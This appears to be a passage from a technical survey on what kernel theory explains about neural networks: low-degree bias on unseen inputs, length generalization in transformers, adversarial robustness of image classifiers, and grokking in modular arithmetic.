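The theorem describes the limit in which d grows while the target and the missing region depend on a fixed number of variables. In the voting example, the limiting outputs are 1 at (−1, −1, +1) and −3 at (−1, −1, −1). If the eigenvalues are exactly 1/dᵏ, kernel regression with 15 variables, 12 of them irrelevant, outputs 0.98 and −2.52 at these points. With 40 variables, it outputs 1.00 and −2.81.

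The activation function also matters. Random ReLU features represent odd degrees from 3 upward only weakly, much as ReLU networks without bias terms can't represent odd frequencies from 3 upward on the circle. A model built on these features therefore needn't favor degree 3 over degree 4. When the target contained x₀x₃x₄x₅ and x₀ was always +1, a ReLU model gave equal weight to this product and to x₃x₄x₅. A model with a polynomial activation learned the lower-degree product, as the theorem predicts.

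### What trained networks learned

Abbe and colleagues then trained 12-layer transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on inputs with 15 variables. One target was

x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁,

and the training data left out the half of the inputs where x₁x₂x₃ = −1. In the other half, each product of two variables equals the third, so the lowest-degree interpolator is x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂. In the missing half, each product is the negative of the third variable, so this rule gives exactly the negative of the right answer every time. The transformers learned something very close to it.

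Abbe's group also tested the voting example with 37 irrelevant variables added. The random features model learned the lowest-degree rule, and the transformer learned it with a small remainder of the degree-3 product, which the group calls leakage. Leakage was larger in a fully connected ReLU network with four hidden layers and in a very wide network scaled to learn features.

The majority treats all three voters alike and the lowest-degree rule doesn't, but no network recovered the majority. Penalizing outputs that changed when the variables were reordered did help on another target, which added up the products of three neighboring variables around a ring of 15. Training left out the inputs whose first three variables were all −1. The lowest-degree rule has an average squared error of 8 over all inputs. The transformers' error was 8.14 without the penalty and 0.95 with it.

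The same reasoning helps explain why networks often fail on problems longer than those they trained on. One example is the parity function, the product of all the variables. If the training inputs never contain more than r values of −1, some function of degree r or less matches parity on all of them. For r = 6, this function outputs 127 on an input with seven values of −1, where the parity is −1. When r was smaller, fully connected networks trained on 15-variable parity learned less of the full product and more low-degree products.

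Abbe and colleagues also used the bias to speed up learning. They first trained a network on inputs with few values of −1, then gradually added the rest. The network learned the parity of 30 variables, which the same network failed to learn with ordinary training on up to 100,000 examples.

The evidence that transformers fill gaps with the lowest-degree function is still experimental. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why transformers generalize better on functions of low degree. But it assumes an idealized training procedure that finds solutions insensitive to small weight changes, and its guarantee applies to test inputs from the training distribution, not to a region left out of training.

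### Where the lowest-degree rule fails

Large learning rates weaken the bias toward low-degree functions. Fully connected networks trained on the product x₀x₁ with (−1, −1) left out put more weight on that product as the learning rate rose. The lowest-degree alternative still had more than half the weight at every rate that allowed stable training.

The bias can also disappear when the target is dense, meaning it depends on most or all of the variables. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on the product of four variables with one fixed at +1. With no irrelevant variables, the transformers almost recovered the true function. Adding only a few irrelevant variables restored the lowest-degree rule.

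Another exception is transformers with causal attention, in which each input position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Without an explicit position encoding, these transformers kept about half of the original two-variable product for two of the eight placements tested, and much less for the others. Restoring the position encoding removed most of the product that had remained.

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that the rule often fails when variables have more than two values. They trained a transformer to multiply two variables that could each be −1, 0 or 1, but at least one of the two was always 1 in training. The lowest-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. The transformer instead learned a function of degree 4, approximately

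(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2.

For these values, this is the smaller of x₁ and x₂. It fits the training data because the smaller of 1 and x is x.

| Unseen pair | Product | Lowest-degree rule | Smaller of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Random features models can break the rule on an even simpler task. The target is the constant 1, and x₁ is always 1 in training. If the other variables each have at least three values, a model with the activation (1 + x)² approaches 2x₁/5 + 3/5, so its output at x₁ = −1 approaches 0.2 instead of 1.

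Pushkin and colleagues proved that the lowest-degree rule holds again for random features if the random weights are very small and the activation is a suitable polynomial. It also holds if each variable's values are evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. The values +1 and −1 are the simplest case of such spacing, which helps explain why the rule works so well for Boolean functions.

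### The AND function and short programs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found a Boolean function for which the lowest-degree rule wrongly predicts what a transformer learns. The function was the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 if every bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. In half the training examples all the bits were 1, and in the rest there was a single 0 among the first 15. The last five bits were always 1, so the lowest-degree interpolator does not depend on them. In the test examples, any 0 was among those five bits. A small two-layer transformer was right on every test example, whereas a network that followed the lowest-degree rule would output 1 every time and be right only on the half with no 0.

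Zhou and colleagues explain this with a different measure of simplicity, the length of a program in RASP-L. This programming language's operations are meant to be easy for a transformer to carry out. Its programs have no loops or branches, and each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They hypothesize that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. AND needs only one line, which searches the input for a 0 and outputs 1 if it finds none. Ignoring the last five bits would lower the degree but take extra instructions.

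This account might also explain the behavior of the transformer that Pushkin's group trained. The AND of several bits is their minimum, which RASP-L includes as a basic operation because a single attention layer can compute it. Neither group tested this connection.

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from inputs longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues wrote short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying symbols that don't repeat. Transformers trained on these tasks also solved longer examples. The researchers knew of no short program for addition, parity or copying repeated symbols, and transformers failed on longer examples of these tasks. Changing a task's format so that a short program existed could make transformers succeed on longer examples. A transformer that wrote out the running parity step by step got perfect results on 50-bit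 sequences after training on sequences of up to 40 bits.

Abbe's group replied that the AND result is a boundary case because every variable is relevant, and their experiment with four variables supports this. Zhou's training set was also unusually narrow, with only 16 distinct inputs out of about a million. The two accounts are compatible if low degree describes sparse targets well and program length matters more for dense ones. But none of these experiments varies the number of irrelevant variables in the AND task, which would be the most direct test.

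The lowest-degree rule is easier to use for prediction than the shortest-program rule because it gives a definite number for every unseen input. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable, and they can't predict how far beyond the training lengths a transformer will succeed.

Later work formalized the idea with C-RASP, a related language built around counting. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account of length generalization its authors know of. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), if a C-RASP program solves a task, an idealized learner will eventually find a solution that works at all lengths. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable formula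 can give the length of training examples needed for C-RASP programs in general. For a restricted version of the language, training examples whose length is exponential in the size of the program are enough.

### Building the missing rule into the network

In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to change what transformers predict in the missing region by controlling attention, which determines how much each position draws on the others. They designed an attention pattern for each target and added it to the attention scores as a mask, which training could still adjust. For comparison, they also used two methods to set the initial weights to produce nearly the same pattern. The table shows average accuracy in the missing region over five runs.

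| Target | Ordinary transformer | Pattern in initial weights (two methods) | Pattern in mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of two variables | 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 60% | 64%, 70% | 100% |
| Products around a ring | 4% | 59%, 0.2% | 99% |

On most targets, the attention patterns set by the mask and those set through the initial weights were almost the same at the start. The patterns under the mask hardly changed during training, while those set through the initial weights had changed greatly after ten passes through the data. Masks with random or uniform starting values didn't reliably help, so the benefit came from the pattern and not from the extra parameters. The mask also needed large starting values. On the product of two variables, accuracy stayed at 0% with starting values of ±5 and rose to 100% with ±20.

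The ordinary transformers in these experiments only partly followed the lowest-degree rule. For the product of two variables, their average squared error over all inputs was 1.41, while the rule would give 4. This corresponds to an output of about −1.4 at (−1, −1), between the rule's −3 and the correct +1. A higher learning rate may be the reason, since Ma and colleagues started at 0.001, a hundred times the rate that Pushkin and colleagues report for Abbe's transformers.

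The mask was much less successful on the target whose lowest-degree rule has the wrong sign throughout the missing half. It reduced the average squared error there from 14.98 to 5.44, but a network that always output zero would have an error of only 4.81.

Ma and colleagues also tested masks on three-digit arithmetic, using test problems of the same kind as the training problems. After training on 0.4% of all possible additions, transformers with a mask solved 60% of the rest, and ordinary transformers solved 1%.

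Ma and colleagues had to know the target function to design these masks. For the majority function, they could block the interactions between pairs of voters that the lowest-degree rule depends on only because they knew that rule was wrong. They call this an oracle assumption and note that such knowledge is harder to get in domains such as language.

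## Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly. For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel value can change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), and a common limit for each is 8/255 of the brightness range. People can barely see a change of this size, but such changes can make an otherwise accurate classifier get almost every image wrong.

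Adversarial inputs are off distribution even though they are very close to real images, because the training data almost never contain changes chosen to exploit the model. Kang's group found that outputs on them don't revert to a constant. It is puzzling that these inputs fool the model, because kernel regression picks the smallest-norm function that fits the labels. That function is usually smooth, so it shouldn't change much between two nearly identical images.

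Adversarial inputs are possible because a function with a small norm can still be steep if the labels require it, and because many tiny changes can add up to a large one in an input with thousands of dimensions.

### What the kernel's norm allows

As in the bound for layer normalization, write the fitted function as f(x) = ψ(x) · β, where ψ(x) is the kernel's feature vector for x. The norm ‖f‖ is the length of β, so

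|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ D(x, x′), where D(x, x′)² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′).

D is the distance between the two feature vectors, which is small when the inputs are similar. The smoothness prior therefore limits changes in the output only in proportion to the norm, and the norm depends on the labels:

‖f‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ.

Here vᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the matrix K. If the labels have a component along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue, fitting that component exactly makes the norm large.

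For example, with a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1 and training inputs at 0 and 0.1, the table has an eigenvalue of 1.995 for equal labels and 0.005 for opposite labels. The norm is 1 if both labels are 1, and 20 if they are 1 and −1. Since D is 0.1 for these inputs, the bound on the change in the second case is 2, which equals the difference between the labels. The function fitted to the opposite labels is the smoothest one possible by the kernel's measure, but it still overshoots, reaching about 12 near x = −1 and −12 near x = 1.

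Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, base a training method on this relationship. They show that if an adversary can move the feature vector ψ(x) by a distance of up to δ, the largest possible squared error is exactly (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)². Some of these moves don't correspond to any real input, so the formula is an upper limit on the squared error that changes to the input itself can cause. Minimizing it penalizes the norm ‖f‖, much as ordinary regularization does.

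### Fitting noisy labels

Random noise in the labels includes patterns with small eigenvalues, so fitting it exactly requires a large norm. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove how this affects the adversarial risk of very wide ReLU networks in the kernel regime. This risk is the largest squared difference between the network's output within a distance r of a test input and the true value at that input, averaged over test inputs.

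If training stops at the right time, the risk is of order r² plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. No method can improve on this rate for all functions of the same smoothness. The r² term is unavoidable because the true function can change within a distance r. Stopping early keeps the norm bounded because the network has barely begun to fit the patterns with small eigenvalues.

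If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the risk is at least proportional to log(nrᵈ), where n is the number of examples, d the number of input dimensions and r the distance the adversary can move an input. Roughly nrᵈ training inputs lie within that distance of a typical test input. The network reproduces the label noise at each of them, so the adversary can move the test input to the one with the most noise. This lower bound grows without limit as nrᵈ increases, but very slowly. The largest of 100 Gaussian noise terms is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9.

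A model with a small average error can still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Hou and colleagues also analyze a kernel that fits the noise with spikes so narrow that the average error goes to zero as the data increase, but the adversarial risk grows because an adversary can always move an input to a spike. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for two-layer networks, although Hou and colleagues object that its assumptions effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model.

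Hou and colleagues tested their theory on a noisy sine wave, a similar function of five variables, and medical records used to predict the progression of diabetes. In all three cases, the adversarial risk fell at first and then rose as training continued. It rose drastically for the sine wave but leveled off in the other two cases. Combining the predictions for randomly shifted copies of each input kept the risk stable for the sine wave but worked poorly on the other data.

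Noise can't fully explain why image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The theorem assumes a fixed number of dimensions and many training inputs within the adversary's reach, but shifting each pixel value by 8/255 almost never turns one training photograph into another.

### Many tiny changes

Suppose the slope of the output (its gradient with respect to the pixel values) has length 1, with an equal share from each of the 3,072 values. The output then changes at a rate of 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018 for each value. If every value shifts by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the output, the total change is

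3072 × (8/255) × (1/√3072) = √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

With labels of 1 and −1, this would change an output of 1 to −0.74 and flip the predicted label. If each value moved up or down at random instead, the effects would mostly cancel.

| Number of input values | Change if all shifts lower the output | Typical change if shifts are random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 photograph) | 1.74 | 0.03 |
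| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 color photograph) | 12.2 | 0.03 |

Researchers first explained adversarial inputs in roughly this way, according to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023). But this explanation assumes the size of the slope without justifying it. Suppose the images of two classes differ by 0.25 in every pixel value. They are then 13.9 apart, and a function that falls evenly from 1 to −1 over that distance has a slope of only 0.14. The worst shift of 8/255 changes its output by 0.25, which isn't enough to reverse the answer. A slope of 1 is about seven times as steep as this task requires.

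High dimension therefore makes steep functions vulnerable, but it doesn't make functions steep. Even correct labels can lead to a steep function if they contain patterns with small eigenvalues, because fitting those patterns takes a large norm. For example, with a norm of 20, Bietti and Mairal's bound for the ReLU kernel allows the outputs for two inputs of length 1, only 0.01 apart, to differ by up to 2.4, which is more than the gap between the labels.

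How steep the function becomes also depends on the kernel. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) define a model's sensitivity as the length of the input times the length of the output's gradient with respect to the input. In a robust model, sensitivity should stay bounded as the number of dimensions grows. They prove that when only the last layer of a two-layer network is trained, sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of examples, for any network width and many smooth activations.

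Under the NTK, sensitivity can be lower. For activations that give the same output for z and −z, it is of order √(Nd/p), where N is the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of parameters. Sensitivity therefore stays bounded once p exceeds Nd, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This guarantee doesn't cover ReLU, which lacks the required symmetry.

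### Computing a network's weak points from the kernel

*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) tests whether kernel theory predicts which small changes to an image will fool a trained network. The kernel regression formula gives the slope of the prediction at any image, so in principle one can find these changes from the network's architecture and training data, without knowing its weights.

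The experiments used two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, trained on the ten MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and airplanes. Only the hidden weights were trained, with a learning rate small enough to keep the networks close to the kernel regime. Adversarial perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

Throughout training, the most harmful directions computed from the kernel closely matched those computed from the networks. Changes computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as changes computed from the networks, and eventually both reduced it to 0%. Random guessing between cars and airplanes would give 50%, so these changes consistently reversed the answer. Networks with different random initializations were vulnerable in nearly the same directions, which may help explain why an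 image altered to fool one network often fools others.

The kernel formula leaves out f₀, the random function that a network computes before training. Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted it from the outputs, but it can itself make a network vulnerable. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove that, for two-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime with inputs of norm 1, shifts of order 1/√d are enough to make the networks wrong on at least 90% of inputs. A network with random weights has outputs of order 1 but a slope of order √d, and in the kernel regime the weights change too little during training to reduce that slope.

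The theorem requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24), where d is the input dimension. If that constant is 1, no width meets both conditions until d reaches about three million, far more than the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. The experiments are more relevant to ordinary images. In them, accuracy dropped sharply at shifts of about the predicted size, and networks became more robust when their weights could move further from their starting values.

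Hou and colleagues prove that wide networks can be as robust as any method, but under different assumptions from Wang's. Their networks start as two identical halves whose outputs cancel, so f₀ and its slope are zero everywhere. Their proof also holds the number of dimensions fixed, while Wang's result concerns what happens as that number grows.

### Robust and non-robust features

As in the section on sine waves, the kernel regression prediction is a sum of components, one for each eigenvector of Θ(X, X):

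f(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x), where fᵢ(x) = Θ(x, X)vᵢ (vᵢ · y)/λᵢ.

Tsilivis and Kempe treat these components as the model's features. A feature is useful if it predicts the class better than chance by itself, and robust if small changes to the input can't reduce its accuracy to about zero.

Cagnetta and colleagues give an example of a feature that is useful but not robust. One input variable matches the label (1 or −1) 90% of the time. Each of d other variables equals 10/√d times the label plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With d = 3,072, one of these variables predicts the label correctly only 57% of the time, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. Shifting each of them by 20/√d, or 0.36, reverses their relationship to the label. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate on ordinary data but less robust than one that uses the first variable.

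In Tsilivis and Kempe's image data, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, but many of the first 100 features were useful and not robust. The pattern was similar for fully connected and convolutional kernels. One of the top features seemed to represent an image's dominant color, and another its horizontal edges. The useful but non-robust features looked like random noise to people.

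If the squares of a feature's values on the training inputs add up to 1, its norm is 1/√λᵢ, so it can change by at most D(x, x′)/√λᵢ between two inputs. A feature with a small eigenvalue can therefore be steep, but it doesn't have to be. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) also proves that NTK features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

A network learns patterns with large eigenvalues fastest, so it fits robust features first. It later adds fragile features, which make it more accurate but less robust.

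Tsilivis and Kempe tried keeping only the robust features as a remedy. They ranked the features by robustness and built new kernels from the most robust ones. This gave some robustness for cars and airplanes. On the ten MNIST digits, they couldn't get useful accuracy without losing robustness, so they concluded that some form of adversarial training is probably necessary.

Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that ordinary training was enough to produce a robust classifier when the training images were altered to contain only robust features, as Cagnetta and colleagues describe. This result is compatible with Tsilivis and Kempe's, although the two seem opposed. Tsilivis and Kempe could only select from the features of a fixed kernel, while a network trained on altered images can learn different features.

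### How adversarial training changes the kernel

In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered to raise its current loss as much as possible. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the empirical NTK of a convolutional network as it trained this way on CIFAR-10. The kernel changed more than in standard training but settled much earlier. More of its weight was on the 20 largest eigenvalues, so the network relied more on its most robust features. The kernel's overall size also stayed orders of magnitude smaller than in standard training. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) cautions that the kernel can keep changing after the early stages.

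In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues tested whether a network's robustness comes from its kernel. They froze the empirical NTK of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, before training, after standard training or after adversarial training. They then discarded the network's outputs and trained a new linear model on the frozen kernel's features. The table shows the linear model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with "altered" meaning adversarial changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value.

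| Frozen kernel | Linear model trained on ordinary images: ordinary / altered test images | Linear model trained on adversarial images: ordinary / altered test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 34% / 0% | 10% / 6% |
| After standard training | 85% / 41% | 85% / 76% |
| After adversarial training | 80% / 55% | 81% / 58% |

For comparison, ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 82% accuracy on ordinary images and 52% on adversarially altered ones. A linear model could therefore get its robustness from the kernel without training on adversarial images. Freezing the kernel also improved accuracy on altered images. It was 62% when Loo and colleagues stopped adversarial training after ten passes through the data and trained a linear model on the frozen kernel, and about 45% when they let the kernel keep changing.

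The result for standard training is surprising because the network that produced this kernel had almost no robustness itself. Loo and colleagues point out that a network's output accumulates throughout training, as in Guo and colleagues' formula. The network had essentially fitted the data by about the 30th pass, mostly using earlier, less robust kernels, so the kernel could contribute little to the output once it became robust.

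This is compatible with Tsilivis and Kempe's finding that networks learn robust features first. Tsilivis and Kempe compared the features of one fixed kernel, while Loo and colleagues compared kernels from different stages of training.

The 76% figure needs confirmation because, as Loo and colleagues acknowledge, their robustness test was designed for ordinary networks and may miss weaknesses in linear models built on a frozen kernel. The 41% figure also varied considerably across their three runs.

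### Whether kernel theory fails here

Kernel theory can account for adversarial inputs to networks in the kernel regime, even though it describes smooth functions and real networks make abrupt errors. Tsilivis and Kempe used the theory to predict which changes would fool their networks, and its predictions were very accurate. The informal argument that a smoothness prior rules out large responses to small changes fails because it ignores the size of the norm and the number of dimensions.

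The objection is stronger for ordinary networks. Loo and colleagues found that adversarial images computed from the initial kernel didn't fool fully trained ResNets at all. Kernel regression with that kernel classified only 34% of ordinary images correctly, so the kernel had missed most of what the networks learned, including the features that made them vulnerable. The general explanation can still apply, because any accurate model that relies on many weak signals is vulnerable to many small changes. But finding the weak points requires the kernel that training produces, and no current theory predicts that kernel for a practical network.

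Recent theory suggests that wide networks can avoid poor robustness. Hou and colleagues show that stopping training early can achieve the best possible rate, and Ribeiro and colleagues found in experiments that penalizing the norm performed well on both ordinary and adversarial data. These experiments used kernel methods and small regression problems, so they are weak evidence about the robustness of today's large models. Hou and colleagues leave open what happens when the number of dimensions grows with the data or the network learns features.

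## Grokking and other sudden gains in ability

A smoothness prior limits how much one trained function can differ between two similar inputs, but not how much further training can change the function. Suppose a network outputs 0 for every input x through step 1,000 of training, and x from step 1,001 on. The function is a straight line at every step, so it is always smooth in x, but the ability to reproduce x appears in a single step. Abilities can also appear suddenly as the amount of data or the size of the network increases, even if each trained network is smooth.

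Kernel theory uses the kernel's eigenvalues to predict the effects of training time and data. With a fixed kernel, the error in each pattern takes 58 times as long to fall to 5% of its starting value as to fall to 95%, so progress on each pattern is gradual. Adding data can have a sharper effect.

### Learning in stages

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated how the error of kernel regression changes with the number of training examples P. In their simplest case, the kernel has only N patterns, all with equal eigenvalues. Without noise or regularization, the error is 1 − P/N, as a fraction of the error from always outputting zero. It reaches zero at P = N, when there are as many examples as unknown coefficients.

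Noise in the labels makes the change more dramatic. If the noise has variance σ², the error is

(1 − P/N) + σ²P/(N − P) for P < N, and σ²N/(P − N) for P > N.

With N = 100 and σ² = 0.1, the error is 0.6 at 50 examples, 1.0 at 90 and 9.9 at 99. It then falls to 1.0 at 110 examples and 0.1 at 200. At 99 examples, just before it has enough data, the model does far worse than one that always outputs zero, because it uses nearly all its degrees of freedom to fit the noise. Going from 99 to 110 examples removes most of the error, although the kernel never changes.

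Kernels with several groups of patterns go through such a transition for each group. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, the NTK of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so its eigenfunctions are polynomials, and those of the same degree share an eigenvalue. There are on the order of Dᵏ patterns of degree k, so the model needs about that many examples to learn them. In 100 dimensions, there are 100 linear patterns, 5,049 quadratic ones and 171,600 cubic ones.

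The table shows the share of each part of the target that the theory predicts the model has learned, on average. The model's kernel gives each degree half the total weight of the degree below.

| Training examples | Linear part | Quadratic part | Cubic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 38% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 58% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 96% | 24% |
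| 1,000,000 | 100% | 99.7% | 84% |

If a task depended on the cubic part, increasing the data from 100 to 10,000 examples would seem to barely help. With another hundredfold increase, the model would learn most of the task. The transitions are wider than in the simplest case because the kernel's weight on higher degrees acts as regularization. The parts of the target that the model can't learn yet also act as noise, even if the labels are exact.

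The predicted learning curves matched kernel regression on artificial data in 100 dimensions. They also matched networks with 50,000 hidden units learning a linear function in 25 dimensions, until the training set became too large for the infinite-width approximation. Someone who knows the kernel and the target can therefore calculate where these jumps will occur, which is hard to do from the error curve at small sample sizes alone.

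### Memorizing modular addition

Addition modulo p wraps around at p, like the hours on a clock, so with p = 12, 9 + 5 = 2. There are only p² pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on such tasks could reach perfect training accuracy while failing on the test questions, then learn to answer those much later in training. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

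Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, explain the early failure with a theorem about kernel methods whose kernel has a certain symmetry. If such a method trains on fewer than Cp² of the questions, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on p, its expected squared error is at least half that of always outputting zero. To do better, it must see at least a constant fraction of all possible questions, however large p is.

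The symmetry comes from how the network receives its inputs. Each number is encoded as a list of p entries, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Any two different numbers are equally far apart, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes between 3 and 5. Renaming the numbers makes no difference to a network that starts from independent random weights, and the same must be true of the kernel methods in the theorem.

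A simple kernel of this kind shows why they struggle. Its value depends only on whether two questions share their first number, their second number, both or neither. Suppose 3 + 4 is missing from the training set. The most similar training questions have 3 in the first place or 4 in the second. None of them has the answer 7, because changing only one of the two numbers changes the sum, so they all support wrong answers.

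The general proof uses the fact that every renamed version of the addition table is equally hard for such a method. The method's prediction combines n functions, one for each training example, and n functions can't approximate so many different tables unless n is comparable to the number of possible inputs. The theorem concerns squared error, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether the method must also choose the wrong answer most of the time.

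They also prove that NTK regression can fit the training data perfectly with a moderately wide network. A network in the kernel regime can therefore memorize its training questions without learning to add, which matches the first phase of grokking.

### Escaping the kernel regime

The second phase needs a representation in which the numbers have an order. Mohamadi and colleagues construct one from waves. For each whole number k, the wave

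cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

equals 1 if c is the right answer to a + b. If c is wrong, the waves for different k cancel when added together. Trigonometric identities split each wave into products of functions of a, b and c. The networks they study can compute these products because their hidden units square their inputs. The new features place the numbers around a circle, so 3 and 4 become neighbors.

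In the experiments, a tiny penalty on the largest weight pushes the network out of the kernel regime after it has fitted the training data. Mohamadi and colleagues chose this penalty to imitate the effect of Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. They prove that networks that fit the data with a nearly optimal margin relative to their largest weight need to train on only about p^(5/3) of the p² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The required fraction therefore shrinks as p^(−1/3). If the constant factor were 1, the fraction would be 25% for p = 64 and 10% for p = 1,000. They don't prove that gradient descent will find such a network, but it did in their experiments.

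Two further results support the explanation. The empirical NTK changed by orders of magnitude more after the network had fitted the training data than before. Starting from smaller weights also shortened the delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy, and could remove it. A network that starts with tiny weights must increase them a lot to fit any labels, so it leaves the kernel regime before it can memorize. However, starting from smaller weights makes training slower.

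### Kernel machines that grok

If grokking comes from a change in the kernel, it shouldn't require a neural network. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the Recursive Feature Machine. This algorithm first fits the training data exactly by kernel regression. It then measures which input directions affect the prediction most, by averaging products of the prediction's gradients over the training examples. It stretches the inputs along those directions and fits the data again. Repeating these steps changes the kernel in each round, without gradient descent.

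For arithmetic with p = 61, the training error was zero in every round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100%. The theorem by Mohamadi and colleagues covers only kernels chosen before seeing the data, so this result doesn't contradict it. The result supports their view that the kernel has to change, and shows that grokking doesn't depend on anything specific to neural networks.

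In the final features, the strength of the interaction between a value of the first number and a value of the second depended only on their difference (or sum) around the circle. The features for multiplication had the same structure after the researchers reordered the numbers so that multiplication became addition. The researchers also built random features with this structure and gave them to an ordinary kernel machine, which learned the tasks without any further changes to its kernel. A fixed kernel can therefore learn modular addition from part of the data if it already encodes this circular structure.

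Many functions answer all p² questions correctly but differ on other inputs, such as a blend of 3 and 4. Mallinar and colleagues argue that their kernel machines and neural networks learn the same Fourier method, and so would also agree on these unfamiliar inputs. But their proof covers only kernels with hand-built features trained on every question, not the features that either system learned from part of the data.

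The kernels of ordinary networks can change suddenly too. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge*, measured how well the NTK matches the training labels y:

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. Higher alignment means that more of the label pattern lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which the network learns quickly. With large learning rates, the largest eigenvalue rises until training is on the verge of instability, then repeatedly falls and rises again. In a four-layer network trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, alignment increased by 0.029 in six steps while that eigenvalue was falling. It lost 0.021 over the next 15 steps, as the eigenvalue rose. A small vision transformer showed a similar staircase. Larger learning rates also led to higher final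 alignment, so the kernel that training produces depends on the step size as well as on the architecture and data.

### Other explanations of the delay

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) argue in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that grokking in transformers is more than a switch from the kernel regime to feature learning. They trained one-layer transformers on addition with p = 113 and found that the final features changed substantially and continuously throughout training, even while the network was memorizing.

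They found that small design choices had large effects on the delay. Layer normalization before the transformer's fully connected layers gave the fastest generalization. Applying it only to the inputs that determine attention scores prevented generalization within 10,000 passes through the data. Their explanation is that the fully connected layers can memorize by using the size of their inputs as a shortcut, and normalization removes that information. Normalizing the inputs that determine attention scores, by contrast, makes attention less flexible.

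Singh and colleagues also found a problem with some earlier evidence. Chizat's group had shown that multiplying a network's output by a large constant α makes training lazy, and Kumar and colleagues used this to control grokking. To keep the steps comparable, Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α², which is correct for plain gradient descent with the squared loss. Singh and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam in which α hardly affects the step size, so dividing by α² changes the actual step size and the strength of the weight penalty. A larger α delayed generalization with this adjustment but sped it up without it.

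This criticism concerns when the theorem about fixed kernels applies, not whether it is true. If a transformer is never in the kernel regime, the theorem can't explain why the transformer fails on test questions early in training. Mohamadi and colleagues, however, reported that simple transformers left the kernel regime only after fitting the training data. They tracked the NTK, while Singh and colleagues tracked the features fed into the output layer, and the two groups also trained their models differently. Singh and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for other tasks or optimizers.

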